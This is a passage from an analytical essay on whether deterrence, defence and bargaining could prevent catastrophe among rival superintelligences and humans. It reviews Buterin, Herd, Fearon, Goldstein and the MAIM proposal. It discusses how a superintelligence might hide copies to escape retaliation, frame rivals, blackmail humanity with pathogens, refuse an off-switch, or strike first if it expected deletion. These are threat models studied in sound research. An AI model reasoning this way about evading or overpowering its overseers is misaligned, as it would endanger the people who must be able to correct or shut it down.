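Defenders can use the same abilities. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed 271 in a single release. It argued that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. That would be the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software before offering it more widely. OpenAI likewise restricts Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

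These restrictions give defenders a head start until anyone can download a model of similar ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones overall. The Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months for cyber abilities. The head start is shorter if someone steals a closed model or gets around its safeguards.

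In the timing model, whether such a head start is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can install repairs. Suppose attackers lag by 120 days and then need 10 days to prepare an attack. A browser company that can find, fix and distribute a repair within 30 days is safe from them. A power company that needs 200 days to update its control systems is exposed for 70 days. If the lag were 210 days instead, the power company would finish 20 days before the attack.

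Installing a software fix often takes longer than writing it. Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the update. A superintelligent defender could write a fix in minutes and still have to wait for a hospital to take its scanners out of service to install it.

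Defenders can sometimes escape this race by mathematically proving that a piece of software follows its specification, which rules out whole classes of flaws at once. Such proofs have taken too much work for most software, but AI could greatly reduce that work. The proofs cannot protect against a mistake in the specification or an employee who gives away a password.

It is also hard to kill everyone with a computer attack alone. After the American defence secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012, *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* argued that only Russia and China might be able to shut down large parts of the American power grid, and that even they could not cause the physical destruction he feared through computers alone. AI has since made skilled hacking more widely available, so the claim about who could shut down the grid is dated. The claim about physical destruction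 is still somewhat persuasive, because most people would survive a long power cut. The larger danger is an attack that disables the laboratories, factories and communications that people need to respond to another threat.

### Pathogens

The first genome of the COVID-19 virus became public in January 2020, and Moderna designed a vaccine within days. The first volunteer received it in March. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. A year later, fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

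An AI that could design a vaccine in a second would have shortened that delay of almost eleven months by only a few days. It might save more time by predicting side effects or running factories better, and governments facing extinction would probably skip some of the trials. But cells still need time to grow, and people need time to build up immunity.

Since the pandemic, several governments have set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If infections double every four days, they grow about 33-million-fold in 100 days. To have a vaccine ready before half the world is infected, people would then have to identify the threat when only about 120 people had caught it. Today's sewage monitoring is very unlikely to detect an unknown virus that early.

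Some defences work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is. Filters remove particles from the air whether they carry influenza or a new pathogen. A well-fitted respirator protects its wearer in the same way, and ultraviolet lamps damage the genetic material of most microbes. In a 2022 experiment by Ewan Eadie and colleagues, "far-UVC" lamps, whose light barely penetrates skin, reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98 percent within five minutes.

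An epidemic shrinks if each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other person on average. If that number starts at *R*, then

*share of transmission to block = 1 − 1/R*

If each infected person infects three others, blocking slightly more than two-thirds of transmission is enough to end the epidemic. For measles, which can spread from one person to about 15 others in a population with no immunity, the threshold is about 93 percent. If clean air halved transmission and respirators blocked 80 percent of the rest, together they would block 90 percent, which would end the first epidemic but only slow measles.

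Slowing an epidemic can be enough to prevent irreparable damage if a treatment is on the way. Suppose each person infects three others over about six days, so cases double roughly every four days. If clean air and masks cut this to 1.5 people, the doubling time rises to about 10 days. In the earlier example of five superintelligences, the treatment arrived on day 50, ten days too late. If the rivals had slowed the outbreak this much as soon as they noticed it on day 15, the damage would not have become irreparable until around day 83, more than a month after the treatment arrived.

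This works only if the equipment is already in place. A reusable respirator for everyone on Earth would cost about $240 billion at $30 each. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014 alone. Societies accept expensive buildings and constant monitoring because fires spread, and he thinks biological safety could follow the same model. He also cites an observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property, very roughly $1,000 per square foot. If biological disasters became common, rich countries could probably afford to make their buildings much safer.

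Poorer countries might not be able to, and an epidemic that continued there could keep exposing other countries to infection. People also take respirators off to eat and sleep. Clean air does little against a pathogen that spreads through insects or food, and it would not protect crops from mirror bacteria.

### Buterin and his critics

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should deliberately tip the balance towards defence, an approach he called "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. He wants societies to speed up technologies such as air filtration, vaccines and secure software, and to be more careful about technologies that mainly help attackers. His reasons are partly political, because he thinks that where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, people can stay safe without handing power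 to a strong central authority.

In July 2025 Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread without symptoms, activates them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors. Buterin objected that the AI gains almost unlimited abilities while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are now. Yet the world in the scenario is on course to cure cancer and covers huge areas with factories and solar panels. He argued that if the strongest AI can do that by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

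One of the two main objections from those who expect attackers to win is the defender's dilemma, that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Buterin answers that defences work in combination, because a virus has to get past the filters, the lamps, the tests and people's immune systems. If each of four independent layers stops 80 percent of infections, only 0.16 percent get through. But the layers may fail together if they depend on the same electricity supply, or on software that the attacker controls. An attacker who wants to kill everyone also has to succeed everywhere, though this protects people much less if an AI keeps searching for survivors.

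The other objection is that defenders are slow. Nielsen argues that defending against a new threat often takes a coordinated effort by a whole society, and institutions move more slowly than technology. An attacker needs nobody's permission, but a defender that wants to install lamps in a billion buildings needs the consent of their owners and probably the approval of regulators. If the defender finds the attacker's software running on someone else's computers, it may have no legal right to enter them, especially in another country. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2022 that people in charge of a well-behaved AI would be reluctant to let it take the drastic or illegal steps needed to stop a dangerous one.

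Buterin's point about industrial capacity answers only part of the question, because even if a factory could make a billion lamps in a month, people would still have to install them. Institutions can move quickly when people are frightened. By April 2020, within about three months of learning about a new virus, governments had closed schools to more than a billion children. But those governments could see hospitals filling up. If a pathogen caused no symptoms, they would have much less reason to act and would have to trust an AI's warning.

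The two sides partly agree. Like Buterin, Nielsen wants to make the world outside the AI system safer, though he warns that such work has historically been slower, more expensive and less profitable than making AI systems behave. And Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In January 2025 he proposed that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give people time to get ready. The two sides mainly disagree about whether defences could be in place before someone needs them.

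The answer varies greatly between methods:

| Attack | What could stop it after detection | Probable advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Repairs, proven software, offline backups | Attackers at first; defenders if they can fix nearly every flaw |
| Airborne pathogen | Clean air and respirators, then treatments | Attackers, unless the equipment is already in place |
| Mirror bacteria | Sealed buildings, antibiotics, protected crops | Attackers, once the bacteria are established outdoors |
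| Self-copying machines | Destroying them while they are few | Whoever acts first, because the machines multiply so quickly |
| Nuclear missiles | Interceptors, or strikes on the launchers | Attackers |
| Vacuum decay | Nothing | Attackers, if it is possible at all |

Buterin's argument fits the first two rows best, because defenders can prepare for those attacks without knowing exactly what is coming. His critics' argument better fits the other rows and any unfamiliar method that works faster than people can build a defence.

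Rivals could stop those methods only by acting before the weapon was released. B might cut off A's electricity or destroy its laboratory, but such attacks have a mixed record. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme that ran until the Gulf War of 1991. A superintelligence could be even harder to stop, because it might have copies of itself in places its rivals had not found. B would also have to strike while unsure what A was building, and a mistake could start the war B was trying to prevent.

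## Whether mutually assured destruction would restrain superintelligences

Every new British prime minister writes letters by hand telling the commanders of the country's four nuclear-missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. At least one submarine is always at sea, and very few people know where. An enemy that killed everyone in London could still face nuclear retaliation from a crew whose orders it had never seen.

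Rivals that cannot stop an attack may still deter it by threatening to destroy the attacker afterwards. A standoff in which every potential attacker expects this is called mutually assured destruction (MAD). MAD might restrain even a superintelligence that does not care about humans, as long as it weighs gains against losses. Threats cannot prevent accidents or deter an attacker that wants to destroy everything, including itself.

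### What nuclear deterrence requires

A threat of nuclear retaliation works only under four conditions:

- **Second-strike capability.** The victim can still retaliate devastatingly after absorbing the first attack.
- **Attribution.** The victim can tell who attacked.
- **Credible retaliation.** The attacker believes that the victim, or an ally, would carry out the threat.
- **Something to lose.** Retaliation would cost the attacker more than it hopes to gain.

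The United States and the Soviet Union met the first condition by spreading their weapons among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a 1990 joint statement in which the two governments aimed to remove any incentive for a first strike by prioritizing weapons that could survive one. Satellites and radar helped with attribution because they could show where a missile came from.

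The last condition was part of the reason the two countries signed a treaty in 1972 that limited missile defences. A country that could protect its cities would have less to fear from retaliation, so peace depended, strangely, on protecting the weapons while leaving the people exposed.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose an attacker gains *G* if nobody retaliates and loses *L* if somebody does. If the chance of retaliation is *r*, the attack is worth, on average,

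*(1 − r) × G − r × L*

This is negative, so the attacker does better by holding back, when

*r > G/(G + L)*

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 100, a 9 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. This explains why nuclear deterrence can work even when an attacker doubts that the victim will retaliate. Suppose the attacker sees an even chance that the victim's weapons survive, an even chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and an even chance that the victim then carries out its threat. Retaliation requires all three, so its chance is 12.5 percent, still above the threshold.

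If the attacker has backups that cut its loss to 5, the threshold rises to 67 percent, and each of the three chances would have to be above 87 percent.

An attacker who follows this rule closely resembles the "covert adversary" described by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. They use the term "deterrence factor" for the guaranteed chance that honest participants catch a cheat. Those participants only have to catch the cheat, but a superintelligence's rivals would also have to be able and willing to punish it.

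The formula assumes that retaliation wipes out the attacker's gain. If the attacker keeps its gain despite retaliation, the threshold becomes *G/L*. That is 10 percent for the attacker with 100 to lose, but 200 percent for the one with backups, so even certain retaliation of this size would not deter it.

The formula also assumes that waiting is safe. If the attacker expects to lose *W* by holding back, because a rival might strike first, the threshold is *(G + W)/(G + L)*. With a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and a *W* of 50, the threshold rises from 9 percent to 55 percent. The economist Thomas Schelling described how such fears can reinforce each other. When one side becomes more likely to attack because it fears the other, the other side has more reason to fear it.

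### How a superintelligence might escape retaliation

Unlike a country's population, a superintelligence can be copied and stored. A stored copy needs computers and electricity to run, however, and rivals could destroy those. Suppose a superintelligence attacks its rivals, and their retaliation destroys 95 percent of its computers but misses the 5 percent it has hidden. If it can double its computing power every year, it will return to its original size in a little over four years. That delay would matter little to a system that expects to last for centuries, provided its attack left no rival able to interfere.

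Hidden assets can also strengthen deterrence. If B concealed the weapons it would use to retaliate, as Britain conceals its submarine, A would be less likely to attack. But if A concealed its computers too, B would have few targets to retaliate against. Hiding would make the superintelligences that Wenger expects to "stay dark" hard to punish as well as hard to attack.

Deterrence depends on identifying the attacker, and this may be its weakest point. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI spent years investigating an innocent man before it settled on Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. An expert committee later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. A superintelligence would probably hide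 its role better than the sender of the letters did, and it could plant evidence against someone else.

Suppose a superintelligence knows that one of its four rivals released a pathogen but cannot tell which. If it retaliates against one at random, it has a 75 percent chance of starting a war with an innocent party. It could threaten to punish all four, but then each would have less reason to hold back, since it would be punished even if another rival attacked.

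A threat to retaliate may be more credible from an AI than from a human. A submarine commander might decide that killing millions of people in revenge would achieve nothing. An AI could program itself to retaliate automatically and show its rivals the code, although they might doubt that it was running that code.

The attacker, A, could also try to disarm its victim, B. Suppose B has 200 missiles in separate places, and A has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one. On average two missiles survive, and if the attempts succeed or fail independently, A has only about a 13 percent chance of disabling them all. But if all 200 missiles need orders from the same network, A may have to disable only that network.

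### Herd's argument

The AI safety researcher Seth Herd combines several of these problems in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He assumes that developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, and he expects them to build AIs that follow the orders of particular people. If progress is fairly slow, the first owner of such an AI could stop others from building their own only by doing something risky or bloody. If nobody stops them, powerful AI spreads and soon becomes able to improve itself.

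An owner could then tell an AI to hide, make itself more intelligent and find a way to destroy every rival. Herd describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though they would all prefer peace to a general war. Players who meet repeatedly can punish an attack in the next round, but Herd's players get only one round because the losers are dead or powerless.

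Herd thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons mainly because an attacker might lose much less. A leader who starts a nuclear war can expect to lose most of his country. But the owner of a superintelligence might expect to survive in comfort with a few friends and relatives, and then rebuild society as he likes. So *G* is very large and *L* is small in the threshold. Herd also points out that only nine countries have had to keep the nuclear peace, whereas advanced AI might spread to many more actors.

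One reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* replied that biotechnology may favour attackers this strongly, but doubted that most other fields do. This is a fair objection to the claim that whoever moves first wins any kind of war, but it is less reassuring about total destruction, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Other readers expected the peaceful majority to watch for attackers and unite against them. Herd accepts that universal surveillance might prevent such attacks indefinitely, and admits there are good arguments against his scenario.

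Whether deterrence works also depends on what the owners want. Katzke and Futerman think the race to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to victory and would attack only if it expected the other to. If most owners have these preferences, inspections could keep the peace by reassuring them. Herd's bleaker conclusion applies to owners who would rather win than live in peace. Inspections would restrain those owners only by making an attack more likely to fail.

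### Fearon's case for nuclear deterrents

The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI. In an essay summarised in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that nuclear states will remain vulnerable to one another even if AI gains broadly human abilities.

The podcast *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* discusses three ways AI might end deterrence: finding and destroying all of an enemy's weapons at once, disabling the networks that control them, or greatly improving missile defences. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, claims that superintelligent AIs could locate nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If so, according to a commentary from LawAI, the first country to build such a system could soon be the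 only nuclear power, and might demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the world. But the commentary treats this as uncertain because arsenals may withstand such attacks.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report Fearon's answer that states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For example, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, which makes them much harder to hack. He adds that small drones might block some missile launchers with explosives, but would probably miss others and leave perhaps dozens of warheads ready to fire.

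The deterrence threshold supports Fearon here. An attacker with exposed cities needs to be more than 90 percent sure of escaping retaliation, and a single surviving submarine can destroy many cities. The attacker would struggle to become that confident because it cannot rehearse the attack on the real target. Defenders could also use AI to hide their weapons better or protect their networks.

Rendall and his co-authors are less persuaded when Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, humans cannot currently conceive of it. They reply that a threat may be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm them to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison shows why Fearon cannot be certain, but it gives no reason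 to think that a particular countermeasure would fail.

Rendall and his co-authors also warn that fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if no such strike were possible. In a crisis, a state that wrongly believed it was about to lose its weapons might use them first.

Fearon's case for deterrence is fairly strong for states, at least until someone shows that a superintelligence can find missile submarines. Deterrence does much less to restrain an attacker that nobody can identify. Perry World House reports that Fearon thinks advanced AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. Even if the United States and China deterred each other perfectly, somebody else might secretly make a pathogen.

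### Weapons that spare the machines

A nuclear war would damage both humans and AIs. In 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 km above the Pacific, and the electromagnetic pulse put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. Delaney writes that a few such explosions could damage power grids and data centres badly enough to set AI development back by years. An AI that depends on data centres in known places therefore has some reason to fear a nuclear-armed state.

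A pathogen that kills humans cannot infect a computer, so a superintelligence could release one without accepting its own destruction. The destruction would not be mutual, and humans have no equivalent weapon to use in reply. The philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that biological and chemical weapons may be useless against AIs, and that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to threaten.

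For now, AIs need people to run power stations and make chips, so A has something to lose even if nobody retaliates. But companies are trying to build robots that can do such work, and every job a robot takes over reduces what A would lose. The protection would disappear gradually, perhaps without anyone noticing when it became too weak.

Other superintelligences could retaliate on humanity's behalf. But suppose superintelligence A threatens to kill all humans and promises not to touch superintelligence B's computers. B might want humans to live but be unwilling to risk its own destruction to save them. America's allies had a similar worry during the Cold War. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris, and France went on to build its own nuclear forces.

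B's threat would also be weaker than America's, because by the time B could retaliate, everyone it wanted to protect might be dead. Retaliating would not bring them back and might start a war that B could lose. Before the attack, B would have to commit itself to retaliating and convince A that it would keep that commitment. So even if AIs perfectly deterred attacks on each other, they might fail to protect anyone else.

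Goldstein discusses Szilard's 1955 proposal that each side publish a "price list" for the damage the other might do. He suggests matching each human city with a particular cluster of computers, so that an AI that destroyed the city could expect to lose the cluster. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Either measure would give AIs something to lose, but only if they did not keep copies elsewhere.

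### Doomsday machines and blackmail

Herd has wondered whether rivals could deliberately restore mutual destruction. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn considered an extreme way to do this, using a device that could destroy all human life and would cost perhaps $10 billion. Its builders would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer with sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device without human approval.

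Kahn called this a "doomsday machine". It would solve some of the problems of deterrence. The attacker could not hope that the victim would lose its nerve, and the victim would not need to identify the attacker, because the machine would kill everyone. But Kahn argued against building one. A machine that nobody can switch off is both frightening to the enemy and unacceptable to its owner because one mistake would kill everyone.

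The Soviet Union later built a much less extreme system, known in the West as "Dead Hand", that could pass on an order to launch missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The government kept it secret, so it could hardly have deterred anyone. Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* had satirized this problem with a doomsday machine that ends the world before the Soviet premier announces it.

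A doomsday machine that killed only humans would not deter a superintelligence that could survive without them. To deter such an attacker, the machine would also have to destroy the attacker's computers, including hidden ones. Humans could perhaps threaten the world's power grids and chip factories, but nobody knows of a practical way to reach every computer. If someone found one, mutually assured destruction would be a stronger deterrent, but a mistake would also do even more damage.

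An actor able to destroy the world could threaten to do so unless others met its demands. Suppose a victim would lose 10 units of value by complying and 1,000 if the world were destroyed. Complying then has the lower expected loss if the victim thinks there is more than a 1 percent chance that refusing would lead to destruction. But the same threat would work again, and other actors would learn that it works.

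Refusal is a better policy if the blackmailer knows about it in advance and has no reason to attack except to get what it demands. Nuclear states have often found threats hard to use for this reason. A country that threatens to start a nuclear war over a minor demand is threatening to destroy itself, so others assume it is bluffing. Schelling suggested that such a country could instead raise the risk of a war that neither side wanted, and rely on the other side to back down first.

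An AI with a weapon that spares machines would not have this difficulty. Its threat against humanity would be far more believable because the AI could carry it out with little harm to itself. Several blackmailers would be worse than one, because they might make incompatible demands. If A threatened to release a pathogen unless a government closed a data centre, and C threatened the same unless it stayed open, the government could not satisfy both.

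### When bargaining fails

Most disputes do not end in war, because war is destructive. In 1995 Fearon turned this observation into a theory now known as the bargaining model of war. Both sides would usually do better by agreeing to the outcome a war would have produced and avoiding the losses of fighting, so the puzzle is why they sometimes fail to agree.

Goldstein applies this model to humans and AIs. Imagine that they are fighting over some resources worth 1 in total, that the AIs have a chance *p* of winning everything, and that war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources. On average, war gives

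*AIs: p × (1 − d)*

*humans: (1 − p) × (1 − d)*

If war would destroy a fraction *d* of what two sides are fighting over, the amounts they can expect from fighting add up to 1 − *d*, so peace leaves an extra *d* to divide. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

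This works only if the two sides roughly agree about who would win. Suppose the AIs think they have an 80 percent chance and the humans think they have a 60 percent chance. The AIs will demand at least 0.64 and the humans at least 0.48. These demands add up to 1.12, which is more than the 1 available to share.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war. The tests AI companies use to measure their systems do not translate into a chance of winning, and humans have never fought an AI. AIs may also analyse evidence in unfamiliar ways. Humans may be overconfident, because many people think of AI as a tool that could never become an opponent. Both sides have a reason to bluff, and bluffs are harder to see through when neither side knows what the other can do.

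War can also happen when both sides agree about the odds but expect them to change. Suppose the AIs have a 30 percent chance of winning a war against humans this year and an 80 percent chance from next year on. The two sides are competing for resources worth 1 a year for ten years, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.56 a year, or 5.6 in total. If they wait, the best they can hope for is everything this year and 0.36 in each of the next nine, or 4.24 in total, so they do better by attacking now.

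The AIs could prevent this war by promising to take less than their full share later, but nothing would force them to keep the promise once they were stronger. Goldstein cites other work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often avoid war when power shifts gradually. Sudden jumps in ability, which AI developers have sometimes observed, are therefore more dangerous than steady progress.

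Some bargains are difficult because agreeing to them would change the balance of power. If the AIs agreed to give humans an off-switch, they would lose much of their power to resist later demands. Even a limited right to self-improvement would have the opposite effect, giving the AIs more power in the next negotiation.

Once a war starts, the two sides may also fail to limit it. Schelling argued that enemies often restrain themselves by recognising obvious boundaries, such as a river or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If one side fights without limits while the other holds back, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets nothing. Each side then does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Humans and AIs may find this hard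 to believe of each other because they share so few boundaries. For instance, data centres may be inside human cities, and a rule against attacking civilians may mean nothing to AIs, which have no civilians of their own.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks models like this no longer apply when one side is vastly stronger, just as nobody bargains with an anthill before stepping on it. The equations show why, since AIs with a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2 percent of the resources will insist on about 97 percent. Peace is still possible, but humans would get at most 3 percent and could not enforce the agreement.

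Several superintelligences might bargain much better with one another. Rendall and his co-authors mention that advanced AI could help states monitor agreements and make binding commitments, and AIs might do the same among themselves. But a deal that prevents war between AIs need not include anything for humans, just as no African took part when the European powers agreed on rules for dividing Africa.

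### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deliberately echoes MAD. A state that tries to gain control through AI faces sabotage before it finishes building the system, whereas under MAD a state can build nuclear weapons and faces destruction if it uses them.

A state would first spy on its rival's projects. If one seemed likely to produce a dominant superintelligence, the state could bribe an insider to spoil the training, attack the data centre's computers or cut off its power. If those steps failed, it could fire missiles at the data centre. Training the most advanced models takes large data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect, so Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage would be relatively easy. They believe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers.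 Their proposals for making it more stable include building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agreeing on which projects are acceptable.

MAD can deter with a small chance of an enormous punishment, but MAIM needs either very reliable sabotage or a serious danger that the conflict will spread. A state whose project is sabotaged may lose only some money and time. If success is worth 10 and a ruined project costs 1, sabotage has to be more than 91 percent likely to succeed to deter the state from trying.

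Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the ones before it are true. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | about 60% |
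| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the three claims gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI down in practice. These probabilities are one researcher's judgements. Even if all three claims hold, the arrangement might not last for the years or decades that safe development could take.

Other critics doubt that the scheme would work. Delaney and Peter Wildeford, both of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that MAIM would need changes before it met the conditions for deterrence.

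One common objection is that nobody knows how close a country could get to superintelligence before a rival would attack. A nuclear explosion is a clear event, but a country can approach superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which seems worth a war. It could also move its data centres underground or spread the training over many sites. China might be too afraid of American retaliation to attack, or might expect to catch up by stealing the finished model.

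The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that MAIM would work, because it requires every side to believe that superintelligence is coming, that it would be decisive, and that its rivals are prepared to act on this belief. He pointed out that countries have seldom launched preventive attacks, and that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He also questioned what a few months of delay would achieve, and expected human saboteurs to become less useful as AIs did more of the work and checked it for errors. He still thought governments should prepare the option in case they needed it.

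Delaney's review combines his own answers to the critics with those of Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja. An unclear red line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which of its drones a NATO country would shoot down, but it would probably send more if it knew that none would be shot down. A state can also show its limits by starting with small attacks and increasing them slowly. Protecting data centres against sabotage would itself slow the leader down, because it would take time and money.

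These answers are most convincing while AI development depends on a few huge buildings. They are less convincing for secret projects, and they depend on governments judging an unfamiliar danger correctly under pressure. Small attacks may also escalate, since the country under attack has to guess whether the next one will be worse.

Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues also doubt that states would resort to sabotage or preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and cyberattacks might not stop a project. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they do not rule out war, because the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly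 and rapidly improving itself.

MAIM could at best delay superintelligence. If the great powers used the time to develop it together, as Hendrycks and his co-authors hope, they would eventually produce a world with several superintelligences, where the problems of backups, hidden attackers and weapons that spare machines would arise. Sabotage would also be much less useful once a finished system could copy itself.

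Rendall and his co-authors would rather reduce the danger the systems themselves pose. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

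## Who might cause total destruction despite deterrence

A threat of retaliation may not deter people who want everyone to die, or rulers and AIs that expect to lose everything anyway. A faulty sensor could also start a war.

### People who want everyone dead

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The philosopher Émile Torres describes several motives among "omnicidal agents", who would kill every human if they could. Some religious believers think a catastrophe must come before a better world. Some people conclude on ethical grounds that ending all life is the only sure way to end suffering, and some radical environmentalists want to save nature from humanity. Others act from private rage. Eric Harris, who murdered 13 people with a classmate at Columbine High School in 1999, had written in his journal that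 no human should survive.

Wanting to kill many people is much more common than wanting to kill everyone. The organisers of a genocide usually want their own people to live and take over the victims' land. Most terrorists want an audience, and an extortionist needs someone left to pay, so a weapon that kills everyone is useless to all of them. The few people known to have wanted human extinction were mostly isolated and had no means of causing it. Nobody has a reliable count of them, but the motive is clearly very rare. How much its rarity protects the world depends on how many people gain the means to cause extinction.

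People who want to kill many people, but not everyone, could still cause extinction by using a weapon they cannot control. A group that hoped to kill half of humanity might release a pathogen that kept spreading.

Torres divides the human causes of catastrophe into "error" and "terror". In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger add people who accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as a scientist who runs a dangerous experiment to become famous. They put "rational" in quotation marks when describing such people, because each one ignores how many others are taking similar gambles. They think owners of large AI companies who put profit before safety probably belong in this group.

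These gamblers may also be the most likely to act first. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* argues that if many teams could start a self-improving AI and most decline, the one that goes ahead is probably unusually fond of risk or power. Better methods of controlling AI could make this worse, because even a reckless person has a reason to wait until the system will obey its owner.

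### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented group that tried to cause mass death is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara. By the early 1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, a great deal of money, and several trained scientists. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody fell ill because they used a harmless strain intended for vaccines. They also looked for uranium on a sheep station in Australia and built a factory to make the nerve gas sarin by the tonne, but the factory never worked properly.

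The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995, five members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The threat of execution did not deter the cult, although Japan had the death penalty for murder and later executed its leader, Shoko Asahara, and 12 of his followers.

Even Aum probably did not want everyone dead. Asahara predicted a world war that would kill most of humanity, but he taught that his followers would survive it and build a new society. Aum failed largely because it lacked skill. It was rich and had its own laboratories, but it spent years on biological weapons without making one that worked, and it once sprayed a vaccine strain. That record is somewhat reassuring, but a capable AI could supply the missing skill, and a similar group that controlled a superintelligence would not make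 the same mistake.

### Actors with nothing left to lose

Aum's leaders knew the police were about to raid their buildings, and they attacked the subway hoping to disrupt the investigation. Rivals that move to shut down a destructive project could put its owner under the same pressure to attack.

For an actor with nothing to lose, the deterrence threshold rises to 100 percent, so an attack becomes worthwhile even if its chance of success is tiny. But having nothing to lose is not in itself a reason to attack. Most defeated leaders surrender, flee or kill themselves without trying to destroy the world. Those who attack usually have another motive, such as revenge or a slim hope of survival.

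In March 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of the country's own factories, railways and bridges. He told his armaments minister, Albert Speer, that if the war was lost, the German people would be lost too. Speer and many local officials avoided carrying out the order, partly because they expected to go on living in Germany. An AI that used its own robots to carry out its orders would not face this kind of disobedience.

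Fidel Castro took a similar view during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. He expected an American invasion and wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, urging him to strike the United States with nuclear weapons if the invasion came. Castro later said he had assumed that Cuba would be destroyed. Khrushchev, who controlled the missiles and had a much larger country to lose, refused.

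Turchin and Denkenberger expect a race to build superintelligence to create a motive for attack, citing a chess rule that the side losing its advantage must attack. A country that expected to lose everything once its rival finished might attack chip factories and scientists as well as the data centres that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would target. An AI that expected its rivals to delete it could reason the same way. It would have more reason to hold back if it could trust them to let it keep something.

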